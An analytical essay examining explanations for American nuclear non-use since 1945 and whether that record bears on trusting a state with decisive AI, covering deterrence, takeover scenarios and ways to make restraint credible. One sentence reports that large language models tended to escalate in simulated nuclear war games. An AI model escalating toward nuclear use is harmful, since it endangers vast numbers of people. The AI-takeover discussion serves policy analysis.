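Unlike voters, members of the armed forces could in principle stop an attack by refusing to carry it out. In June 2025 Carpenter's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts surveyed 750 veterans and serving troops. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* (2025), 32 percent thought the president should keep sole authority to use nuclear weapons, 47 percent would allow use only in limited and extreme circumstances, and 21 percent said never.

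Carpenter, quoted in the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The Nuclear Taboo*, writes that many Americans with military training now see nuclear use as a war crime, especially if the United States has not first suffered a nuclear attack. Her 2024 survey found that 83 percent of both people with military training and the general public thought a nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal.

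That figure is impressive, but it concerns bombing civilians, and a president could still have used a nuclear weapon on troops in a desert. The 2025 survey is a better guide to attitudes to first use. Of those who favoured limits, 62 percent would allow nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans. Together with the people who said "never", this suggests that about half the sample rejected first use altogether.

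People may obey an order even if they think it is illegal. In the same survey, 44 percent said they would take part in the nuclear bombing of a city if ordered to, 42 percent said they would refuse, and the rest mostly said that it depended or that they would be reluctant. The laboratory also polled 818 active-duty troops. Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports that 69 percent of those who got the bombing question first said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who first answered questions about unlawful orders.

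### Officials in war games

"The public does not make decisions about using nuclear weapons", in the words of the notice for a seminar by the political scientist Reid Pauly (Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*). In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) therefore studied the people who advise on such decisions, using the records of 26 war games from 1958 to 1972. In these games, American officials and officers acted out international crises and then discussed the reasons for their choices.

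Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that players in 12 games said they were reluctant to use nuclear weapons because they feared retaliation. Players doubted the weapons' military usefulness in 9 games and were concerned about reputation in 8. They gave ethical reasons in only 3 and worried about setting a precedent in only 1. Fear of retaliation was the only reason given in 5 games, and lack of military usefulness in 1. Reputation, ethics and precedent were never the only reason given.

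Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. For example, the organisers of one game tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe as they could, but the players still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly called their reason ambiguous, whereas Ludvik thinks it could count as doubt that the weapons would be useful. Pauly's online appendix also describes most of the scenarios in only a few words, such as a "Poland crisis", so a reader has to check the original game records to learn whether anyone would have expected the players to use nuclear weapons.

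Counting ethical remarks may also understate moral feeling. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* made almost entirely military arguments, although revulsion had prompted it, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) finds moral judgment behind the technical talk in RAND's 1950s games. Many of the RAND players had fled or lived through the Second World War. Still, if officials had considered nuclear use unthinkable, some would probably have said so more often when a game gave them that option.

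The officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Playing a war game does not by itself make players cautious, since Rautenbach notes in *Play to prevent* that large language models tended to escalate in simulated nuclear war games. The officials' caution is hard to explain by fear of voters, because nobody in a war game can lose an election, though players may have taken imaginary voters into account. Their worries about reputation included looking like warmongers, possibly to voters, allies or neutral countries.

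### From a made-up war to a real one

War games and surveys share an obvious weakness: no real lives are at stake. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize survey experiments for using fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. *Politically Unthinkable* (2024) argues that nuclear use happens in scenarios but not in practice because scenarios leave out the political difficulties of ordering it.

The 2026 war with Iran allows a rough comparison with the surveys, in which the alternative to using the bomb was a ground war. During the Iran war, 62 percent of Americans opposed sending ground troops, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone* (2026). Only 27 percent had much trust in Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons.

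American deaths also seem to have affected opinion differently in the real war than in the experiments. In the experiments, support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of American deaths expected. But *War with No Rally* (2026), a University of Maryland report, shows Trump's approval falling again in late July after fighting killed several Americans, though according to the report, tariffs and violence against protesters at home were also hurting him. The United States also attacked first in the real war, whereas Iran did in the fictional one. People may be less willing to kill foreign civilians to rescue a war they never wanted.

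None of this shows how voters would have reacted to a nuclear strike that ended the war. The only precedent is August 1945, when 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings, a share that had fallen to 57 percent by 2005 (Gallup 2005). Those bombings came at the end of a total war, and the United States won within days of them. Respondents in modern experiments are likewise told that the bomb will end the war or has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. No president after Truman got such a promise from his generals. The Joint Chiefs had doubts about what the bomb would achieve in Korea, as did the CIA about a war with China.

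Voters would probably have forgiven a president for a nuclear attack that worked, but might well have punished him for one that failed. Leaders' fear of voters therefore came partly from doubts about whether the bomb would be militarily useful. This also suggests that leaders mostly restrained themselves, especially in the winter of 1950, when the public was becoming more willing to use the bomb and the Joint Chiefs still advised against it. Nixon in 1969 is the best example of a president restrained by domestic opinion, but the offensive he gave up was largely conventional.

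Pauly's war games suggest that fear of retaliation and doubts about usefulness restrain officials more than a taboo does. The surveys are evidence against a public taboo in Tannenwald's strict sense, because so many people would accept nuclear use for a military advantage. Better evidence shows that Americans object to bombing civilians, but many set that objection aside when the alternative is losing American soldiers.

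## How to explain something that did not happen

An order to drop a bomb produces a document, like the one General Handy signed in July 1945. But a president who never gives the order seldom has to write down why, and the question may never have come up in a meeting. The historian Francis Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, calls explaining such an absence a "methodological nightmare".

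Gavin asks why there has been no nuclear war at all, and considers three rival answers. Deterrence may have worked. The world may have been lucky, given how many accidents and near misses there were. Or the causes may have little to do with nuclear weapons, since conquering land no longer makes a country rich, for example. He calls these hypotheses largely unprovable. The luck hypothesis is a problem for all four explanations of American restraint, because each assumes that the restraint was reliable.

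### Overdetermination, selection and survivorship

An outcome is overdetermined if several causes were present and any one of them would have been enough. In late November 1950 the Joint Chiefs advised against using the bomb in Korea because of battlefield conditions, world opinion and the risk of a wider war, and Truman himself hated the weapon. He would probably still have held back if any one of these reasons had been missing, so no single reason looks necessary, even though together they were sufficient.

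Tannenwald claims that the taboo is a necessary part of any explanation of the whole pattern. For her to be right, there must be at least one case in which the other reasons alone would not have prevented nuclear use. She can also make a weaker claim, which is easier to believe but harder to check: the taboo made nuclear use somewhat less likely each time, and this effect could add up over many crises.

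Historians face a selection problem when the cases they can study differ systematically from the ones they can't. During the siege of Khe Sanh in 1968, officials in Washington quickly stopped nuclear planning for fear of a leak, so President Johnson never had to decide whether to carry out a finished plan. A list of nuclear attacks that presidents rejected would omit this case. If officials often dropped such plans because they expected the president to refuse on moral grounds, the list would understate the strength of the taboo. If they dropped them because the plans were militarily poor, the list would make nuclear options look more promising than they usually were.

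Survivorship bias is the error of judging a risk only from cases that turned out well. In May 1953 the National Security Council adopted, as a general guide, a plan to use many atomic bombs against China, and the Chinese then accepted an armistice. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald attributes the outcome partly to "Chinese forbearance". If the talks had failed, Korea might now be counted as a case of nuclear use.

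Plenty of historians would have survived to write about a few bombs in Korea, but perhaps not about a nuclear world war. People who study nuclear history will therefore always live in a world where the worst did not happen, however likely it once was.

The absence of nuclear use since 1945 also doesn't show that restraint was reliable, because even quite unreliable restraint could have produced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were ten serious crises and each had a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear use. The chance of getting through all ten would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. With a 20 percent risk each time, it would still be about 11 percent.

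### Tannenwald's test

Tannenwald compares Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She leaves out confrontations in which both sides could destroy each other, because fear of retaliation would be enough to explain non-use there without a taboo. Including Japan lets her compare a case of use with three cases of non-use, and the four wars are far enough apart to show change over time.

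This is a sensible way to remove one rival explanation, but it leaves the others. America's survival also tends not to be at stake in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. And 1945 differed from the later cases in much more than the absence of a taboo, since the United States was fighting a total war and no one had yet seen what the bomb did to a city. With only one case of use, the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

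Fear of retaliation isn't entirely absent from her cases either. In 1953, Eisenhower worried that Soviet aircraft would attack Japan. Her assumption fits Vietnam better. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Russian or Chinese nuclear reply mattered "very little, if at all", though a conventional war with China remained a serious worry.

She next looks for moral language in private records. In September 1967 Robert Ginsburgh, the White House aide who later raised the nuclear question over Khe Sanh, listed seven military measures that might speed up the war. The last, which he called "virtually unthinkable", was to create a wasteland in southern North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons. In March 1968 a group of elder statesmen advising Johnson's government also concluded that using atomic weapons was "unthinkable", apparently without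 discussing it.

The elder statesmen are good evidence for her, because people who hold a taboo would not feel a need to argue about it. Ginsburgh is weaker evidence. His memorandum called using nuclear weapons unthinkable in general, but less than five months later, when a base was in danger, he thought it worth planning for. He warned Wheeler that the question of tactical nuclear weapons might come up and that any plans should stay secret.

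Since a very strong taboo may go unmentioned, both talk and silence can support Tannenwald's explanation. It would count against her explanation if officials discussed nuclear weapons like any other option, without anyone objecting or apologising. The April 1953 staff paper on Korea came close to that, because it contained no discussion of whether nuclear use would be wrong. Her explanation is therefore testable, and it mostly fails for the staff involved.

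She relies heavily on the burden of proof to get around this difficulty. In 1945 the few officials who doubted the bomb should be used bore that burden. By the mid-1960s, according to the weapons scientist Samuel Cohen, anyone in the Pentagon caught thinking seriously about nuclear use in Vietnam "would find his neck in the wringer". Cohen exaggerated, since the Joint Chiefs argued in writing in 1964 that nuclear attacks would be the most likely way to stop a Chinese invasion. But by then much more of the burden clearly fell on those who favored using nuclear weapons.

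It is harder to explain why the burden of proof shifted. Once the Soviet Union could hit American cities, anyone who proposed a nuclear attack had more to justify, whatever people thought about its morality. Tannenwald says that doubts about usefulness account for only part of the change. That seems right, because Cohen's audience rejected even weapons designed to have purely conventional effects on the target, although one meeting is limited evidence.

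### Pretexts, memoirs and a contingent taboo

An official may use moral language as a pretext. General Ridgway condemned preventive nuclear war as immoral when the Army stood to lose money under any strategy that relied on bombers. Tannenwald replies that the people who complained about the taboo also believed it constrained them. Eisenhower and Dulles had no reason to invent an obstacle to something they wanted to do. Alexander Haig, who helped plan Duck Hook, disliked the moral argument too, but wrote in 1992 that it had taken on "the force of religious belief".

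This is her best reply, and it makes it very hard to argue that the whole taboo was invented. But Dulles's complaints are evidence about what he thought other people believed. They can't show that any particular objector was sincere, or that the objection decided what happened.

Memoirs and late interviews are worse evidence than meeting minutes, because people remember themselves as they would like to have been. At a 1997 conference, McNamara said that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable, and insisted that world opinion had "nothing whatever to do" with the decision not to use them. Tannenwald finds the claim about world opinion implausible, given how much public opinion influenced the rest of the war. Nixon told *Time* in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times as president. Kissinger then denied that the government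 had ever considered it in a concrete crisis. Neither statement is strong evidence, because Nixon liked to seem dangerous and Kissinger liked to seem in control.

Other critics accept that officials had moral reservations but deny that these amounted to a taboo. Eden (2010), in *The contingent taboo*, argues that the norm depended on circumstances. According to Goddard and Larkin's summary of her article, debates over whether the United States could and should use nuclear weapons continued through the Korean and Vietnam wars, and were not entirely absent even in 1991. Scott Sagan similarly prefers to call the norm a tradition. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes that the United States never use a nuclear weapon on a target that conventional weapons could destroy. That rule would be pointless for someone who held the taboo absolutely, because it leaves open nuclear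 use against targets that conventional weapons could not destroy.

Military planning supports this view. In the late 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions to fight on nuclear battlefields, which would be odd if it considered nuclear use taboo. Tannenwald answers that norms often develop unevenly and alongside behaviour that contradicts them. She also points out that only the president can order nuclear use, and that presidents have thought about it fairly independently of the military's plans. Her answer is reasonable for Johnson, but not for Eisenhower, who pushed his generals towards nuclear use in 1953.

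Some of the disagreement is about what "taboo" means. The political scientist Harald Müller insists that a taboo allows no exceptions. Carpenter and Montgomery think it can, just as most people condemn killing but excuse it in self-defence. Either usage is fine, but they lead to different forecasts. A taboo with an exception for national survival would have constrained the United States in every war it has fought since 1945, but it might fail in a war that threatened the country's survival, where it would matter most.

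### How much a moral objection should count

A small calculation can show what private moral language is worth as evidence. Suppose an official says that using the bomb would be wrong. He may sincerely hold the taboo. Or he may oppose the bomb because he thinks it useless, and find the moral argument a convenient excuse. Before hearing him, a historian thinks the two equally likely. The rule for updating is

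odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if he is sincere ÷ chance of the evidence if it is an excuse)

All the percentages below are invented. The last two rows each start from the 67 percent reached in the second.

| What the official does | Chance if sincere | Chance if an excuse | Resulting belief that he is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on moral grounds in public | 60% | 60% | 50% |
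| Objects on moral grounds in private | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Then rejects a weapon he thinks useless | 95% | 95% | 67% |
| Then rejects a weapon he thinks would work | 80% | 20% | 89% |

The public statement is not evidence either way, because someone making excuses would be just as likely to say the same thing. The private statement is some evidence that he is sincere, since he has less to gain from posing in private, but it is far from conclusive. Even a sincere objector has only a 60 percent chance of voicing a moral objection, because some people who have one make only military arguments, as the JASON scientists did in their study of Vietnam.

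The last two rows show why so much of the Korean record is uninformative. Almost everyone rejects a weapon they think is useless, whatever their morals. If they think it would work, those whose moral objection was only an excuse should usually change their minds, so anyone who still refuses is much more likely to have meant what they said.

Real cases are harder to interpret because an excuse can hide more than one reason. For example, Truman may have refused to use a nuclear weapon on the Yalu dam partly because he feared a wider war with China. Suppose this fear raised the chance that he would refuse even without a sincere objection from 20 to 60 percent. His refusal then raises our belief in his sincerity only from 67 to about 73 percent.

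### Splitting the explanations further

The calculation treats "sincere" and "excuse" as single causes, but neither is. Goddard and Larkin make a similar complaint about recent research on non-use, which mostly tests self-interest against morality. They argue that researchers merge two self-interested causes, cost and credibility, and treat moral norms as fixed rules, overlooking how people argue about them.

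Deterrence depends on how much damage a nuclear war would do and on credibility, which is how firmly the attacker believes that retaliation would follow. If the damage would be great enough, even a small chance of retaliation should deter an attacker. A threat of greater damage can also be less credible. Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation threatened enormous damage, but critics doubted that he would carry it out over a local war, because doing so could be suicidal. A threat to use one small weapon is easier to believe but less frightening.

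Fixed rules also differ in what they forbid. A taboo forbids any use of nuclear weapons, while the rule of noncombatant immunity forbids only uses that target civilians or kill too many of them. Goddard and Larkin cite a survey in which Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, which suggests that some people object to the weapon itself.

Larkin and Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, think both rules leave out what people do when their principles conflict. In 1949 the US Navy and Air Force competed for the support of Congress, appealing to the protection of civilians or the right to retaliate in self-defence. In the 1980s American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence because it relied on threatening mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that this was a reason to build more accurate weapons, which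 would kill fewer bystanders. Larkin and Goddard describe such disputes as a contest between the taboo and harm reduction.

The distinctions matter most for precise, low-yield weapons. Goddard and Larkin cite a 2009 estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos with Minuteman missiles would kill 3 to 4 million people, while precise weapons might kill as few as 700. China has since built hundreds more silos, so the figures are out of date, but they illustrate how much the choice of weapon could change the death toll. Their predictions are as follows.

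| Why leaders hold back | What precise, low-yield weapons should do |
|---|---|
| Cost | Make use more likely, because it would do less damage and might provoke less retaliation |
| Credibility | Make use less likely, because opponents would take threats more seriously |
| Taboo | Make no difference |
| Noncombatant immunity | Make use more likely, because fewer civilians would die |
| Norms that people argue over | Either, depending on who wins the argument |

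Colby's case for more limited nuclear options is largely a credibility argument, while critics who call tactical weapons a gateway drug are closer to the cost argument. So two people who both explain non-use by self-interest can want opposite policies. But cost and credibility mainly explain restraint between nuclear powers, and are much less helpful in explaining why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in 1991 against Iraq, which had none.

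The contested-norms account has an obvious weakness. It allows either outcome, so it is hard to refute. It is mainly useful for helping researchers decide where to look. On this account, for example, campaigners who condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate may help the advocates of precise ones, who can answer that theirs are not. Goddard told an interviewer that nobody knows what the new weapons mean for non-use.

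Waiting to see what happens won't help much either. The Navy has had a low-yield Trident warhead since late 2019 and has not used it. If the warhead had doubled the yearly chance of nuclear use from 0.1 to 0.2 percent (again, invented figures), the chance of seven years without nuclear use would have fallen only from 99.3 to 98.6 percent.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Better evidence would have to come from cases where the explanations predict different things:

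- A private record in which commanders tell the president that a nuclear weapon would work, the enemy has no patron likely to fight and the allies approve, and he still refuses because it would be wrong. This would be the strongest evidence for a taboo. No known decision in Korea or Vietnam meets all these conditions.
- A full account of what Johnson told Wheeler on 2 February 1968. If he talked about Moscow and Beijing, that would favour fear of retaliation, and if he talked about newspapers and Congress, it would favour political cost.
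- Early drafts of the 1991 war plans. The final plans contained no nuclear options, which fits both a taboo and a lack of need. Drafts might show whether planners had looked for nuclear targets and found none worth attacking, or had never looked.
- The records of the 2025 and 2026 wars with Iran. Some defence officials reportedly thought that only a nuclear weapon could completely destroy Fordow. If anyone proposed using one, the reply would be unusually informative, because the target resembles the last row of the probability table.
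- War games in which serving officials face the same crisis but get different descriptions of the weapon. If they become readier to use it when they hear that it is precise and would kill few civilians, their objection was probably to killing civilians. If they refuse it either way but accept a conventional weapon with the same effects, that would favour a taboo, provided the organisers had ruled out retaliation and allied anger.
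- Nuclear use by another country. If American leaders hold back mainly to avoid setting a precedent, they should become less restrained once somebody else has set it. If they think nuclear use is wrong, they should have the same reason to refuse as before.

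## 2024 to 2026: does American restraint show who could be trusted with decisive AI?

Historians still disagree about why the United States held back after 1945, but some people already argue that its restraint shows it could be trusted with decisive AI, since it did not use its atomic monopoly to rule the world. Decisive AI means AI that would let its holder prevail over every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. The usual term for that position is a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

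### What decisive AI would have to do

The main obstacle to AI being decisive is nuclear retaliation. A country with the best army and the best hackers would still not prevail over Russia or China if either could destroy its cities in reply. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that decisive AI would have to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. It would also have to raise military power suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it.

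Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, would probably do both. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Patell and Guest note that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also argued in 2025 that AI might upset nuclear deterrence.

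The Gulf War shows what better technology can do to an army, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Luisa Rodriguez summarises an interview with two sceptics, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who point out that nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target, so an attacker could hardly ever be close to certain of success. They think even a 95 percent effective strike would not change the stakes. China has around 600 warheads, so such a strike would leave 30. They think the most plausible way to prevent retaliation is to hack the networks that connect leaders to their weapons rather than attack command bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground.

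Others doubt that the first country to build the best AI would gain so much from it. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in June 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, expects caution, office politics and a shortage of data centres to slow its use. These obstacles would probably delay robot factories a good deal, but hacking requires much less construction. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains conflicting expert views on whether such AI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive power more widely available.

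### The argument in its advocates' words

The argument from the atomic monopoly has four steps:

1. From 1945 to 1949 the United States could have dominated the world.
2. It chose not to.
3. It held back because of something lasting in its character or institutions.
4. It could therefore be trusted with the greater advantage that decisive AI would bring.

Elon Musk took the first two steps in a 2023 interview. He said that "the United States could have taken over everything and it didn't", and that it had helped to rebuild Europe and Japan instead (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). But he was answering a question about China, and this part of the conversation was not about AI.

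In a May 2026 post, a user of the social network X connects American nuclear restraint to AI. Huffman (2026) reproduces the post in *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb*. The user quotes Musk, predicts that AI will give a handful of people a bigger advantage than the nuclear monopoly did, and asks "who do you want it to be?" The user concedes that nothing guarantees the same restraint again. Huffman agrees, but adds that "in the absence of other data, it is the way to bet".

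Aschenbrenner relies more on institutions. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says that American checks and balances have held for over 200 years and that the government has decades of experience with nuclear weapons. He wants the United States and its allies to get clearly ahead, then promise China that they will not use superintelligence against it. Yet he writes in *Situational Awareness* that anyone would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to use such power.

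Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related case in 2024. Katzke and Futerman quote his call for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", which he hoped could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. His argument depends on the kind of government that would hold the advantage, so it could be sound even if the argument from the monopoly failed. But anyone who makes it has to account for August 1945, when a democracy with the only atomic bombs dropped two of them on cities and most of its voters approved.

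### Could the United States have taken over the world?

A writer in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says that the Americans could "theoretically" have used their nuclear monopoly to become an unchallengeable world government. In practice, they probably had too few bombs to win a war against the Soviet Union. Musk said that the United States would not have had to lose any soldiers, but American planners expected a long ground war.

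In an online discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one participant thinks the United States probably had a decisive advantage "but didn't push it". Another suggests that killing millions would have been politically unacceptable, so what counts as a decisive advantage depends partly on a country's values. This is a good point, because a government that refuses to kill millions has fewer ways to win. But in 1949 the Harmon committee considered an attack that might kill 2.7 million people, and did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender.

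The second step leaves out that the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first atomic test, and that later presidents made nuclear threats. Aschenbrenner himself mentions Eisenhower's and Kennedy's threats over Berlin, and calls it "kind of insane that that went well".

Mallaby draws the opposite lesson from the monopoly. Because the only atomic attacks came when one country had the bomb, he thinks somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising. But the monopoly lasted four more years after August 1945 without another attack, and two bombings in three days at the end of a total war are weak evidence that a monopoly leads to use. Those four years don't show much about American virtue either, since a war would probably have gone badly.

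Musk has better evidence in the rebuilding of Europe and Japan, which was generous by the standards of most victors. It also served American interests, because the United States needed strong allies against the Soviet Union. A country with decisive AI would have no such rival, and so less reason to be generous.

### Would the same restraint hold again?

Patell and Guest describe two problems with predicting a country's conduct from its record. The power shift problem is that a country may behave differently once others can no longer hurt it. The type shift problem is that a country's aims can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

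Doubts about the bomb's military usefulness and fear of retaliation and political backlash explain most of the American restraint since 1945. Decisive AI would by definition work and defeat retaliation, and its holder would depend much less on allies. That would leave mainly the leaders' own moral objections, for which the historical evidence is weakest. Even those might not apply. Truman hated the bomb because it killed children, but a takeover by hacking might kill few people. This leaves open whether governments could develop a new norm against such a takeover.

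The nuclear record also shows the type shift problem, since Eisenhower, who was much keener to use the bomb, replaced Truman in the middle of the Korean War. In 2024, Patel objected to Aschenbrenner that the next president might be Donald Trump, and that American institutions had nearly broken several times. Aschenbrenner answered that they had held. Patel replied that this was like saying nuclear war must be unlikely because it has not happened in 80 years. Patel's argument is stronger, since institutions that nearly broke several times may have survived by luck.

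Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of decisive AI would also have a decisive advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier. The atomic monopoly never tested this danger, because a president could not use atomic bombs to govern the country. Aschenbrenner argues that the US military could already kill every civilian in the country, but that laws and courts restrain it. However, soldiers can refuse orders, and he warns elsewhere that a dictator's robot police would not. He proposes AI that follows the constitution, which would help only if developers could make it do so reliably and nobody in power could retrain it.

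If somebody is going to get decisive AI, the United States may well be a safer holder than China, because it has elections, courts and a free press. But the nuclear record adds little to that case. The United States is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. It is also the only one that has had a monopoly on them, so nobody knows what China, Russia or Britain would have done with one.

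### How a leading country could bind itself

The United States could try to make its restraint believable instead of asking others to trust its record. Patell and Guest examine how it might convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling."

Making a promise is easy, so an aggressive government would make one too. A promise becomes believable if breaking it would do serious harm to the government that made it. Theorists call making such a promise tying one's hands. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain *V* from dominating a rival and suffer a penalty *m* for breaking its word. It would keep the promise only if *m* were at least as large as *V*. *V* could be enormous, so embarrassment would not be a large enough penalty. American voters also might not mind a broken promise to an adversary. Even American promises to allies have not always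 lasted. Aschenbrenner's model for an inner circle of allies is the 1943 agreement that gave Britain a say over the bomb, which the United States negotiated its way out of in 1948.

Spending money in advance to show good intentions works no better. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it would be willing to spend as much. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a country recovers by behaving well. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked anyone. But the United States might be strong enough to take the chips back by force, and a loss that looks large today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

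A country could also give up the option of trampling altogether, for example by building AI that refuses to help with it, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to verify that these systems worked as described, that the country had no others in secret, and that the AI would not help build a successor without the same limits. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. The Baruch Plan of 1946 ran into a simpler version of this trust problem, because each side wanted the other to give something up first.

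Patell and Guest also suggest more ordinary measures, such as giving Congress more say over a first strike. They think no single measure would be enough, though several together might be. Much depends on how sure the rival is of the danger. In their model, the rival loses *c* if it goes to war now and a larger amount, *B*, if it is trampled. The rival therefore does better to attack the United States if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above *c*/*B*, which is the old case for preventive war.

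If being trampled would be five times as bad as a war, a rival attacks when it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent. Suppose it gives even odds that decisive AI is possible, even odds that the United States would then get it, and even odds that the United States would then use it to trample others. The overall chance is 12.5 percent, so the rival waits. If it becomes certain that decisive AI is possible and that the United States would get it, the chance rises to 50 percent, and the rival attacks unless American promises can bring it below 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why modest reassurance might be enough while rivals are still unsure, and why it could fail once they are sure.

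### Why rivals might not wait

Katzke and Futerman doubt that rivals would wait to learn whether the United States could be trusted. People who want America to race for superintelligence assume that it would be decisive and that governments know this. If they are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and would have to stop it before it succeeded. They might hack data centres and chip factories or attack them with conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

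Such a project would be hard to keep secret because it would use a great deal of power and equipment. A rival could keep up by stealing the technology if its spies got in, and would have more reason to attack if they didn't. It might hold off if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave much time for safety.

Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger. He told Patel that a country falling behind would have an "enormous incentive for first strike", and that the United States might have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation. He concludes that the United States should build a commanding lead, but such a lead might make a rival desperate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would deter any country from trying for dominance, much as the threat of mutual destruction deters nuclear war.

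History gives mixed guidance on how a rival would respond to an American lead in AI. During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union stole atomic secrets and built its own bomb rather than attack the United States. But the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe, and decisive AI might leave a rival with no comparable protection. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States could, so a strike on American data centres would be far riskier, and a rival would probably try espionage and deniable sabotage first.

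Katzke and Futerman also begin with the atomic monopoly in a shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025). They stress that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before.

They describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other side will too is above one in nine.

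The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning a race. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think even the winner would risk war, losing control of its AI, and the end of its democracy. Americans who trust their own government with decisive AI would set it higher. At 9, they would hold back only if they thought China was at least 50% likely to do the same. Above 10, they would race whatever China did.

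## 2025 to 2026: could a norm like the nuclear taboo restrain decisive AI?

If a leading country cannot make its promises about AI believable, a shared norm might still restrain it. The nuclear taboo did not depend on a treaty or on trust in the US government, and even officials who wanted to break it had to take it into account. Whether AI could acquire such a norm depends partly on how closely it resembles nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

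Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also software, which inspectors cannot easily detect. Private companies develop most of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful. Nuclear history provides terms for discussing deterrence and stability, shows why proposals such as the Baruch Plan failed, and makes ambitious ideas like international control easier to take seriously.

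This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that a norm would form again. The nuclear taboo developed under particular conditions that may not hold for AI.

### The conditions behind nuclear restraint

After August 1945, everyone who argued about the bomb could picture what it did to a city. Even so, the world's response to Hiroshima was less unified than several works in Hatz's review suggest when they contrast it with today's disagreement about the risks of AI. Most Americans approved of the bombings at the time, and the UN's atomic commission gave up on international control within three years. Revulsion spread slowly, helped by later events such as the Bravo test of 1954. So the present disagreement about AI does not rule out a similar norm.

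But no use of AI has caused horror comparable to Hiroshima, and waiting for such an event would be especially risky with decisive AI. After the bombings, foreign governments, churches and American voters were still free to object to any further use. The first use of decisive AI might leave its victims unable to prevent a second, even if it caused as much horror.

A takeover by hacking might also cause little horror, since it might kill few civilians. The attacker could even present the takeover as a way to end the danger of nuclear war.

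Soviet nuclear forces grew in the same decades as the nuclear taboo, so fear of retaliation gave American leaders a growing practical reason to respect it. The holder of decisive AI would not have that reason for restraint. Hatz reports a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

Allies would also lose influence. Britain and Japan once had leverage over the United States through their airfields. Similarly, a few governments could now slow an American AI project, because the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, whose factories depend on Dutch machines. These governments would have much less influence over a country that already had the chips and could use AI to make more.

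Finally, everyone knows who would be responsible for an American nuclear attack, because only the president can order one. In an AI project, engineers, executives, officers and officials would each make part of the decision. More people could refuse, but each could also more easily believe that somebody else was responsible.

### Where the line would be

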